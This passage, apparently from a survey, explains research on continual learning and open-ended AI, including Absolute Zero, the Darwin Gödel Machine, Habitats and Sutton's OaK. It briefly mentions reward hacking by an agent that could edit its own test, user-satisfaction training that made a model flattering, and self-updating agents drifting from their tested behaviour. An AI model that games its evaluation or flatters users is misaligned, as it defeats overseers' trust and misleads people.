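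With less than three months of 2026 left, the published evidence doesn't support Douglas's prediction. The best system in *Continual Learning Exam*, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments, but it completed all five assignments in only 23.3% of the series. These scores depend on both learning and general ability, so they don't measure how much of the failure came from poor learning. The prediction is hard to judge because Douglas didn't define a satisfying solution, and companies may have systems they haven't announced.

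Lambert's view has fit the test results better so far. The leading systems all had frozen weights, and in *Continual Learning Bench* keeping the history in context was hard to beat. But these tests cover tens of questions rather than months of work, and nobody has yet published a comparison of frequent weight updates with a long context in a leading model over months. Lampinen adds that a system can be useful without learning this way. A mathematician might master a new field more efficiently than a language model does, but the model could still find something new in it.

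## Systems that invent their own tasks and objectives

A model that learns from its users still depends on them for problems, and once it has mastered those, it has little left to learn. Some researchers therefore build systems that produce their own tasks and, in a few cases, their own rewards. Nobody can write a complete test for such a system in advance, so researchers need another way to tell whether it is still producing anything new.

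### Surprising but learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, base their definition on an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce. They call the products artefacts, which could be aircraft designs, policies or proofs. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's loss when she predicts artefact T after seeing the first t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is an even later artefact T′ that she finds harder to predict:

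E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

It is learnable if seeing more artefacts always helps her, so that whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A system is open-ended for an observer if it keeps surprising the observer and the observer can learn from it. A series of increasingly strange aircraft could be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which would learn nothing from it, or for an alien who already knew all about aircraft and would never be surprised.

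Television static fails on novelty. The observer can learn how often each shade appears, but a frame a year from now is no harder to predict than the next one. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels keeps surprising her, but it fails on learnability because having watched the old channels doesn't help her predict the next.

A solved game also lacks novelty. Someone who has learned the whole strategy of a perfect checkers program won't be surprised by its play. Go is not solved, and Hughes and colleagues consider DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo narrow but open-ended, because its training kept producing policies that could beat people who had studied the earlier ones. They don't consider language models trained on a fixed dataset open-ended, since an observer could eventually learn everything in the dataset.

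The definition also admits some dull systems. Suppose a dot moves one step left or right at random every second, and the observer's loss is the squared error of her prediction of its position. Her best guess is that the dot will be where she last saw it, which gives an expected loss of T − t. This grows as T moves further into the future and shrinks as she sees more, so the dot passes both tests. Hughes and colleagues rely on the observer's loss function to determine what is interesting, and they require her to fix it without knowing anything about the system. Even the definition therefore depends on a loss function that somebody has to choose.

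### Keeping what is different

The oldest of these methods, novelty search, does not reward progress. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed it in the late 2000s. It scores a candidate by the average distance between its behaviour and the most similar behaviours so far. If a simulated robot finishes its run through a maze 2, 3 and 4 metres from the three nearest earlier finishing points, it scores 3. This worked well in a maze where heading for the exit led into dead ends. But in an open field, a robot could keep scoring by walking further away.

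Quality-diversity methods look for behaviours that are both different and good. The best-known one, MAP-Elites, divides behaviours into cells and keeps the best example in each. Suppose the cells for the delivery robot combine speed and noise. A slow, quiet policy that delivers ten parcels replaces one that delivers eight, even if a fast, loud policy in another cell delivers thirty. The slow policy may later lead to a better one. But the designer chose speed and noise as the measures, so a robot that learned to open doors would get no credit for it.

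POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, also varied the problems. It paired simulated walkers with terrains and repeatedly made small changes to the terrains, keeping new versions that were neither too easy nor too hard. It occasionally tried a walker from one terrain on another. Some walkers eventually crossed terrain that walkers trained only on that terrain could not. Hughes and colleagues consider POET novel because the changes are unpredictable and learnable because each change is small. The random dot meets both criteria for the same reasons, so POET's more impressive achievement is that its walkers kept learning to cross the new terrain.

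Other agents set their own goals. They pick something they can't yet do, reward themselves for doing it and keep the resulting skill. Voyager (2023) did this in the video game *Minecraft* without changing any weights. Its language model suggested the next task, wrote a program to carry it out and stored the programs that worked.

A system can keep inventing new goals that are no more interesting than the old ones. A robot that can carry a parcel ten metres could practise eleven metres, then twelve, and make measurable progress each time. The curiosity rewards described earlier don't prevent this. OMNI, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model to choose which learnable tasks are worth doing, on the theory that the model has learned from people's writing what they find interesting. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC, also uses the model to write the code for new environments. *Hyper Algorithm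 Design Agent* (2026) points out that the agents in these systems still can't rewrite the mechanism that improves them.

### Puzzles that a computer can check

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both sets and solves programming puzzles. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output. The program might double a number and add 1, which turns 3 into 7. The model has to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that makes the program return a given output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Python runs the code to check the answers. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

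The model also gets a reward for each puzzle it proposes. It makes several attempts at the puzzle, and if s is the share that succeed, the reward is

- 0 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − s otherwise.

If the model attempts each puzzle eight times, the reward is 0.5 for a puzzle it solves four times and 0.875 for one it solves once. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest puzzles that the model can solve at all, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours moderate difficulty.

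Python also filters the proposals. A program has to run without errors, avoid certain risky packages and give the same output twice. (A program that returns heads or tails at random would pass this last check half the time.)

These are average scores in per cent for several models based on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Model | Training problems from people | Programming | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
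| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

Absolute Zero had the best overall score, although models trained on maths problems were better at maths. The comparison isn't exact, because the models started from different versions of Qwen. Qwen's maths scores may also be misleading, since a related model improved even with random rewards. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points from Absolute Zero, compared with 4.5 from training on problems that people had collected. The "zero" also doesn't count pretraining, which included a great deal of human-written code.

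Larger models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On tests similar to the puzzles, the two larger models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the smallest seemed to have levelled off.

### Why self-made puzzles run out

Later work has mostly tried to keep this kind of training from stalling. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero, a similar system, typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds. A proposer can change the wording of a question while testing the same skill, so *R-Diverse* compares the skills that questions require, including questions from earlier rounds. Its models kept improving for five rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also finds that the questions stagnate early, and that standard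 diversity measures don't detect this.

The solver can also disrupt training. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) observed that when a solver starts giving nearly the same answer on every attempt at a problem, it solves each problem either always or never. Under Absolute Zero's formula, every proposal would then earn 0, leaving the proposer nothing to learn from. A training method that kept the solver's answers varied avoided this.

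Success rates also don't show whether a task teaches anything useful. A model might solve half of a set of crossword clues and half of a set of equations, but only practice on the equations would help it with maths. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a proposer if practice on its task would change the solver's weights in a direction that also helps on a reference set of problems. Suppose the solver has two weights, and changing them by (1, 1) would help on the reference problems. A task that would change them by (2, 1) moves them in a similar direction, since 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 is positive. A change of (1, −3) gives 1 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −2, so that task would move them the wrong way. For programming, the reference set is a fixed collection of problems with correct solutions. This makes the invented tasks more useful, but the system then depends on problems it didn't invent.

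*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies the approach to optimisation problems. The proposer writes a mathematical problem, code to solve it and a story that describes it. The solver must recover the mathematics and code from the story alone. Over 15 rounds, the system chose hard problems for half of the practice, medium ones for 30% and easy ones for 20%. The solver's rewards came from external checks of the mathematics and code.

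### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical Gödel machine that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, built around a language model with frozen weights. The agent studies its failures on a benchmark, suggests a change and edits its own code. The new agent joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code.

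The system usually picks high-scoring agents as parents, but it also favors those with few working children, and every agent has some chance of being picked. Keeping low-scoring agents eligible matters because a change that lowers the score now may help later. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agents learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. In a version where the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. In another version, which kept only the latest agent, a bad change made further progress harder.

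On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set, so nearly a third of the apparent gain came from luck or from changes that suited those 50 tasks. The SWE-bench figures also come from a subset that guided the search. Some of the improvement was general, though, because the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot. With a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

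According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), one of its successors, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rates an agent by combining the scores of all its descendants. An agent that scores 35% but has descendants scoring 50% would then be a better parent than one that scores 40% and whose descendants do no better. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a task, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

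The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on its task and its method of improvement both being programming. An agent that got better at writing poems wouldn't necessarily get better at rewriting itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses a fixed procedure to suggest changes. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure part of the code that the agent can edit. Its agents improved at programming, reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. The agents also added a memory and a record of past performance, which helped them produce better agents for an unrelated task, marking Olympiad-level maths solutions.

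AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs other than itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model repeatedly alters a population of programs and an evaluator scores the results. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 7 for 2×2 matrices, and therefore 7 × 7 = 49 for 4×4 ones. AlphaEvolve's other uses include data-centre scheduling and circuit design, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

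AlphaEvolve can use MAP-Elites to keep its programs varied, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, but it doesn't choose its own problems. People describe the problem, write a first program and supply the evaluator. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

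### Habitats: a population of rewards

The systems above invent tasks, code or solutions, but people decide what counts as success. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) lets the reward functions themselves evolve, with no task chosen by people. Eureka also had a language model write reward functions, but for tasks that people had chosen.

Each member of its population is a reward function, written in Python, together with a policy trained on it. The function can keep a record of earlier steps, so the reward need not be Markov. Habitats then scores every policy under every reward. Suppose the population of a card game looks like this:

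| Policy trained to lay out | Score for rising cards | Score for evenly spaced rising cards | Score for three of a kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising cards | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Evenly spaced rising cards | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Three of a kind | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A member survives if its policy scores highest under its own reward and beats random play. Here the first member is eliminated because the second member's policy is better at laying out rising cards, even though it trained for something else. The rule removes rewards that are too hard to learn from and rewards that another member already covers.

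Habitats also calculates two measures of the population, after rescaling each column to run from 0 to 1. Specialist quality is the average score of the policies under their own rewards, which in the example is (0.89 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.96. Behavioural diversity is the average distance between pairs of rows, where the distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two rows treated as vectors. The first two rows are 0.11 apart and the third is at a distance of 1 from both, so the diversity is (0.11 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.70.

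A language model called the Planner receives the survivors, the table and both measures. It chooses how many new rewards to create, picks up to three parents for each and writes a short instruction. A second model, the Mutator, turns the instruction into code. If the code doesn't run, the Mutator can retry up to three times. Habitats then trains a new policy on each new reward and leaves the surviving policies unchanged.

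### What Habitats produced

Bolouri and colleagues tested Habitats in a card game with no rules for winning and in three physical simulations: a cart with a pole, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "cheetah". They ran it three times in each and compared it with two simpler versions. Direct mutation leaves out the Planner, and independent generation also leaves out the parents. This was the behavioural diversity of the final populations:

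| | Habitats | Direct mutation | Independent generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Cart and pole | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Hopper | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cheetah | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

On average, Habitats' diversity was 1.8 times that of direct mutation and 2.5 times that of independent generation. Its final specialist quality was also slightly higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.82 and 0.75, though direct mutation had higher average quality across all generations.

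The rewards were varied. In the card game, one required the middle card to be the highest, another required the first two cards to add up to the third, and later ones combined such rules with prime numbers. In one run, a policy trained on a complicated arithmetic reward replaced four specialists at once, and the population shrank to a few broadly capable policies. New rewards then made the population more varied again. The cheetah learned to crawl, jump on the spot and gallop backwards.

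Three runs per environment is very few for results this variable. The card game's final diversity had a standard deviation of 0.20 between runs for Habitats and 0.27 for direct mutation. Bolouri and colleagues also ran the card game for 30 generations in two experiments with apparently identical settings, and Habitats finished with a diversity of 0.61 in one and 0.49 in the other.

A more basic problem is that the Planner is given the measure that Bolouri and colleagues use to compare the methods. It is instructed to treat a diversity below 0.3 as a sign that the population is becoming too uniform, and to respond with radical changes. Direct mutation gets no such advice, so the result partly reflects a language model following its instructions. The Planner can't make up a high score, since the policies still have to learn different things. But by the 0.3 threshold, the final hopper and cheetah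 populations were too uniform.

The scores also lack a common scale, because each method's diversity depends on the rewards it invented. Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a fairer comparison, which tests whether the policies are useful for something else. They had fixed ten other card tasks beforehand and kept them out of the prompts. For each method, they froze 15 policies and trained a new policy to choose among them at every step. They compared this with an ordinary policy that learned each task from scratch over 20,000 games. A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so an average of 0.5 means that the two did equally well:

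| Games of training on the new task | Habitats | Direct mutation | Independent generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 20,000 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

The frozen policies were clearly useful, though the comparison doesn't count the computation used to evolve them. Habitats' advantage over direct mutation was small. It was less than one task in ten at 10,000 games, and direct mutation was slightly ahead at 5,000.

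The new tasks were also close to those Habitats had been inventing. They included sorting cards, matching three cards and making a "sandwich" with the same card on both sides, and Habitats had evolved rewards for all of these. It may have found skills of general use, or researchers and language models may just come up with similar card games. The prompt for the cheetah gives "running backward" as an example of an interesting objective, so the backward gallop wasn't entirely Habitats' invention.

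The choice of language model made a large difference in Habitats. In the card game, final diversity was 0.80 with Gemini 4 Argon, 0.49 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.38 with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Although Habitats has no fixed task, what it invents depends heavily on what its language model tends to suggest.

### Who chose the judge?

All these systems leave something outside their own control that determines which results count:

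| System | Fixed judge | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| POET | Limits on how easy or hard a terrain can be | Its researchers, who also chose which features of the terrain could change |
| OMNI | A language model's sense of what is interesting | Its researchers chose the model, whose taste came from human writing |
| Absolute Zero | Python and a formula for difficulty | Its researchers |
| Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents | Benchmarks and other set tasks | Their researchers, mostly using tasks that other people had written |
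| AlphaEvolve | An evaluator | The user |
| Habitats | The survival rule, applied to rewards that a language model suggests | Its researchers wrote the rule and the prompts, and chose the model |

Hyperagents come closest to controlling everything, since they can edit the procedure that improves them. Zhang and colleagues also tried letting them change how the system selects parents, but kept this out of the main experiments. The evaluation stayed fixed, which is sensible because an agent that could edit its own test could get a perfect score by making it easier, a form of reward hacking.

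*Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested what happens when nothing checks the tasks a system invents for itself. A proposer wrote small programs, and a solver predicted their output. Normally, a task could enter training only if its program ran correctly. When the researchers removed this check, training collapsed and never recovered, whichever rewards they used. Surprisingly, it collapsed faster when the proposer's reward depended on correct answers while the solver's reward came from its own judgement. The study repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operations to rule out a quirk of Python as the cause.

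Programs are easy to check by running them, but stories and moral arguments have no comparable test. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that in such areas a proposer tends to propose neat, familiar tasks and neglect rarer ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. The proposer also has no success rate to show which tasks are too easy or too hard. A language model could act as the judge, as in OMNI, but the system would then be limited by that model's judgment.

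A system can keep improving under a fixed judge. The rules of Go never change, but a program that plays against itself faces a better opponent whenever it improves. Habitats' survival rule is similar, because a policy has to beat whatever else is in the population. A benchmark is more restrictive, because an agent that solves half the problems can at most double its score. After that, the benchmark can't distinguish an improvement from a random change.

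### Has anything kept going?

So far, the novelty of systems studied for long enough has tended to level off. AdA, a 2023 agent from DeepMind, trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks in simulated 3D worlds. Its training favored tasks it could learn from, but its novelty began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the network, and call such a system finitely open-ended. They expect POET to stop producing novelty once its walkers can cross every terrain its settings allow.

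The newer systems have had less time. The Darwin Gödel Machine was still improving when its 80 rounds ended, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether it would have continued. *Hyperagents* makes no claim of unlimited improvement. In the longer of Habitats' card-game tests, diversity settled near 0.6 well before the 30th generation, and Bolouri and colleagues say their environments were too small and their runs too short to support a claim of unbounded evolution.

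A flat diversity score doesn't prove that Habitats had stopped producing new rewards. The score compares the members of one generation with one another, so it could stay at 0.6 whether every reward was replaced by something new or nothing changed. To distinguish these cases, someone would have to apply Hughes and colleagues' test over time, by training an observer on the early generations and measuring whether later ones are still hard for it to predict and whether its predictions improve as it sees more of them.

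## Proposed designs for agents that learn throughout their lives

Absolute Zero generates puzzles and Habitats generates rewards, but neither is a complete agent that could look after itself for years. Several well-known researchers have sketched such agents. Some of the parts exist and have done well in tests, but the complete designs are still proposals, supported largely by the researchers' own judgement.

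### A reward for collecting pebbles

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) suggested that even a simple reward could produce intelligence if the agent lived in a complicated enough world. The paper asks which abilities an agent would need to pursue a single goal very well, whereas the reward hypothesis is about whether rewards can express every goal.

Silver and colleagues describe an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it would have to recognise pebbles, find beaches and understand the tides. Eventually it might persuade people to help, or found a company. Similarly, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to remember where it buried its nuts and mislead other squirrels about where they are. The researchers conclude that the choice of reward may matter little, since many different goals in the same world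 require the same abilities.

As evidence, they cite AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose only reward depended on whether it won or lost. It discovered new openings in Go, and the same method produced a different set of skills in chess. They acknowledge that these games are far narrower than the world an animal faces.

A perfect pebble collector would plausibly need many abilities, but it's much less certain that an agent could learn them. Silver and colleagues only conjecture that it could, and they give no guarantee about how much experience it would take. Suppose the agent can pick up 1,000 pebbles a day by hand, while founding a company would bring in none for 200 days and then 100,000 a day. With a daily discount of 0.99, the company is worth about 13 times as much. But the agent would get no reward in those 200 days to show that it was on the right track, so an agent learning by trial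 and error would probably keep collecting by hand.

Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can also learn by predicting its observations, planning ahead and watching others. That would help, but the outcome then depends heavily on the learning method, and they specify neither the method nor the reward. If almost any reward produces intelligence, an agent's intelligence doesn't show that its reward was a good one. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might build a company to collect them, and people who like the beach may object.

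*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues against using a single number as the reward, because a weighted sum of several goals can rule out sensible compromises. Suppose a robot has three options, which score 10 for speed and 0 for quiet, 0 for speed and 10 for quiet, or 4 for both. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4 and one of the extremes always scores at least 5, so the robot never chooses the compromise. Scoring each option by the lower of its two numbers would favour the compromise, so this example counts against weighted sums rather than against all single-number rewards.

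Vamplew and colleagues' more practical argument is that an agent that learns about each goal separately can adapt almost immediately when its priorities change, like the animal that kept separate values for food and water. An agent that receives only the total reward has to learn again. They accept that a single reward could be enough for some abilities, such as imitation. *Reward is not enough* (2022) goes further and argues that maximising reward has been shown to work only in a limited class of applications and doesn't explain intelligence in general.

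### Rewards from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose "grounded" rewards, which measure what an action leads to. For example, a grounded reward for a cake recipe would come from someone who had eaten the cake, whereas in ordinary training on human feedback, an expert might reward the recipe because it looks good. They argue that if raters judge an agent's ideas in advance, the agent can't discover anything better than the raters can recognise.

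Many consequences can be measured, such as exam results, heart rates and energy use. Silver and Sutton suggest choosing among them with a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with its user and its surroundings and produces a single reward. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The network is then adjusted according to how satisfied the user is.

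The delivery robot could learn at two levels in the same way. Suppose its reward is the number of parcels it delivers minus w times the noise. A fast round delivers 5 parcels with a noise of 3, and a slow one delivers 3 with a noise of 1. If w is 0.5, the fast round scores 3.5 and the slow one 2.5, so the robot learns to hurry. The office manager complains, and w rises to 2. The fast round now scores −1 and the slow one 1, so the robot learns to slow down. A few complaints change w, and the robot can then learn from thousands of measured rounds.

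Unlike most theories of continual learning, this proposal allows for people changing their minds. But it relies on user satisfaction, the kind of signal that probably helped make GPT-4o too flattering. Grounded measurements can also mislead. For example, a language tutor rewarded for exam results could learn to teach only what is on the exam.

Silver and Sutton's main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program, and won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence for learning from consequences when a computer can check each result immediately, but much weaker evidence for an assistant that must work out over several months whether its advice improved someone's sleep.

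### How OaK would build its own skills

An agent with years of experience also needs a way to organise it. Sutton's design for this is OaK ("options and knowledge"). In a lecture reported by The Tech (2026), he argued that the world is too big for engineers to supply all the concepts an agent will need, so the agent has to become more complex while it runs. An OaK agent would start with no specific knowledge of its world, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*.

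NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* lists three special features. Every part of the agent keeps learning, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent continually creates new abstractions. It creates them in five steps, which MIT CSAIL also describes. With the delivery robot as an example, they might go like this:

1. The robot creates a new feature, a signal that picks out something about its situation, such as "I am in front of the open lift".
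2. It turns the feature into a subproblem, which is to get to the open lift.
3. It learns to solve the subproblem. The result is an option, which galtay, in notes on one of Sutton's talks, defines as a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. It uses the model to plan.

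Planning with options can take far less computation. If a trip takes 60 steps and the robot can move in four directions at each step, there are 4⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁶. If the same trip takes three options from a list of ten, there are only 1,000.

OaK is a form of reinforcement learning, so its main reward comes from outside the agent, and the agent makes only its subgoals. In 2022 Sutton and colleagues proposed connecting the subgoals to the main reward by giving an option the ordinary reward along the way and a bonus for ending where the feature is present. If reaching the lift brings a bonus of 2 but the short cut crosses wet paint, which carries a penalty of 3, the robot has a reason to go another way. In small simulated worlds, options learned this way were more useful for planning than several alternatives.

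In those experiments, the researchers supplied the initial features. Creating good features is harder, because there are endless useless ones, such as "I can see an even number of ceiling tiles". Sutton's general solution is to generate many candidates and test them.

### What Oak Lab wants to build

In 2026 Sutton and Khurram Javed left the research company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, as BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports. Sutton thinks current deep learning is "weak and inefficient", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, he and Javed discussed their aim of building a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts.

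Javed admitted that this is impossible with current technology, since just storing that many weights would probably take more power. He thinks it could become possible in five to ten years. Sutton's estimate assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need about 200 watts in five years and 20 watts in ten.

Sutton also called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He proposes giving each weight its own step size and combining this with continual backpropagation, which replaces little-used units with new ones. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would hardly change them.

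In the earlier example, the network had to add 2 minutes to its prediction for trips through a new security gate. If the gate's weight has a step size 50 times that of the lift's weight, training adds about 1.96 minutes to the gate's weight and 0.04 to the lift's. The prediction for the original trip then rises only from 2 to 2.04 minutes. But if there is no gate and only the lift's weight applies, a small step size only delays the damage to the original prediction. The agent therefore needs the right features as well as the right step sizes. Javed added that developers couldn't apply these methods to an existing language model, because the network has to learn its step sizes from the beginning.

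MuZero and Dreamer, both cited in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026), learned a model of the world and planned with it in games. Sutton therefore overstated the case when he said at one point that there were no examples of such a system. Javed said, more carefully, that nobody has done it with abstractions the system discovered for itself. Step five of OaK is thus still untested in the form Sutton wants. In the podcast, neither founder reported any results from Oak Lab.

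### Watching, acting and switching between them

Dupoux and colleagues start from a different complaint. Engineers decide when and how a system learns by collecting its data, choosing its losses and rewards, and arranging the stages of training. A toddler with a new toy decides for herself when and how to learn about it. She may shake it, watch another child play with it, or stop and think.

Two of the three parts of their design are System A, which learns by observation, and System B, which learns by action. Infants learn by observation when they become better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language, and children learn by action when they learn to walk. System A can't choose its data and has trouble telling causes from coincidences, while System B needs a great deal of practice and a well-specified reward. The two make up for each other's weaknesses, since A can give B a model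 of the world to plan with and a curiosity reward, and B can collect useful data for A.

System M, for "meta-control", monitors a few internal signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty, energy and pain, and uses them to open or close the connections between A, B and a memory of past events. It doesn't process images or movements itself. If the delivery robot comes to an unfamiliar door, for example, M might respond to the large prediction error by letting B try the handle while A learns from the result. At night, M might shut off the camera and train both systems on the day's memories.

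M's rules would stay the same throughout the agent's life. This seems to conflict with the fact that people learn new ways to learn at school, but Dupoux and colleagues answer that M could follow fixed rules and still send a teacher's words to A and B as material to learn from, or let them learn from imagined events.

They propose to find M's rules by simulated evolution. A set of parameters φ, which plays the role of genes, determines M and the starting state of A and B. During a life, the agent changes according to

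(Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env),

where Env is the environment. M has no subscript because it doesn't change. At the end of the life, a fitness function scores the agent, and evolution adjusts φ. Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward had the same two levels, but this one would also design the learning process. People would still write the fitness function and build the environments.

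The search could require a huge amount of computation, because each life gives only one result and Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of lives. Suppose a life lasts a year and the simulator runs 1,000 times faster than real time. A million lives would then take one machine 1,000 years, or 10,000 machines about five weeks. A simulator that fast would probably have to leave out much of what makes the real world hard.

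Other researchers have built parts of System M, such as programs that replay their most surprising memories or decide how long to plan before acting. Dupoux and colleagues describe the whole design as a blueprint and think fully autonomous learning is probably decades away.

### A built-in sense of discomfort

LeCun had already proposed a design with a fixed source of direction in 2022. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the design's cost module, which produces a single number measuring the agent's discomfort. The module has a hard-wired intrinsic cost, which covers things like damage and breaking built-in rules, and a critic that learns to predict future intrinsic costs.

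Suppose the robot can cross a wet floor, with a 10% chance of a fall that has a cost of 20, or take a detour that uses energy at a cost of 0.5. Crossing has no immediate cost, but an accurate critic predicts an average future cost of 2, so the robot takes the detour. The critic serves the same purpose as a value estimate in reinforcement learning, but predicts costs instead of rewards.

The 2022 design fixes what the agent is penalised for, while the 2026 design fixes the rules for how it learns. Neither makes it easy to specify what people want. A penalty for falling over needs only a sensor, but a penalty for upsetting someone requires the agent to recognise that the person is upset and that it was the cause. If this recogniser is hard-wired, its mistakes are permanent, whereas a recogniser that learns can change part of the agent's goal.

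| | Silver and Sutton | OaK | LeCun's 2022 design | Dupoux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of direction | Measured consequences, combined according to user feedback | An outside reward, and subgoals the agent makes | Built-in costs | Internal signals, shaped by evolution under a hand-written fitness function |
| Fixed at the start | The aim of satisfying the user | General learning methods | The intrinsic cost | System M's rules |
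| Learned | Policy, world model and reward function | Features, options, models and step sizes | World model and critic | Systems A and B |
| Protection against forgetting | No specific method | Separate step sizes | No specific method | Replay, and control over when each part learns |
| Evidence so far | Success in games and formal proofs | Tests of separate parts | Tests of models that predict video | Fragments in other systems |

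### The case for larger language models

On the Sequoia Capital podcast, the interviewers Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin argued for continuing with language models. They said general skills can stay in the weights while personal details go into the context (whether a long enough context could replace weight updates is a separate dispute). When developers run out of human text, they can generate more data, build as many simulated worlds as they like, and use the loss to see which data helped. Huang pointed to newer self-driving car companies that train mainly in simulation. Lin added that people learn most of human knowledge from school rather than from their own experience.

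Javed replied that engineers have to build those simulators and keep correcting them. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. He also argued that people have to decide which generated data are good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. Absolute Zero's self-made puzzles are a partial counterexample, since Python can check the answers. But no simple program can check whether generated data would teach a drone to navigate by echoes like a bat, which was Javed's example.

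The two sides disagree less about training than about what happens afterwards. Javed accepts pretraining as long as learning continues after release, and Sutton called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. Silver and Sutton count DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on language models as an early sign of the era they predict. If such models keep improving, both sides could cite them as evidence for their views.

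Language models have a large practical advantage for now, since they already do a wide range of useful work and none of the rival designs has produced a comparable system. Javed expects the new methods to do worse before they do better. That may be true, but then poor early results wouldn't count against them, and investors and researchers would need another way to tell whether a method needs more time or is a mistake.

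### Drifting away from what was tested

If the delivery robot updates itself every night, after a year it will be 365 updates away from the version its developers tested. Sutton described Oak Lab's biggest ambition as a mind that stays coherent "rather than drifting off into crazy land". He was talking mainly about whether the system's knowledge stays correct, but its behaviour could drift too.

Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to understand. They also think continued learning could make agents safer. An agent could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour, and user feedback could correct a bad reward before it did much harm. In their example, people's concern changes the reward of a paperclip-making agent before the agent uses up the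 Earth's resources.

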